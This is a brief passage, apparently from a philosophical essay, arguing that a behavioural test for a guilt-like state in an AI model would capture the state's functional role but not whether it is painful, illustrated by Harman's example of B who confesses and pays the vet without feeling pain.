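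A model that passed would have a state that did much of what guilt does in people. The test would not show whether the state was also painful, because it measures only the state's causes and its effects on the model's behavior. Harman's B confesses and pays the vet without feeling any pain, so a probe that found the source of his confessions would not have found guilt.
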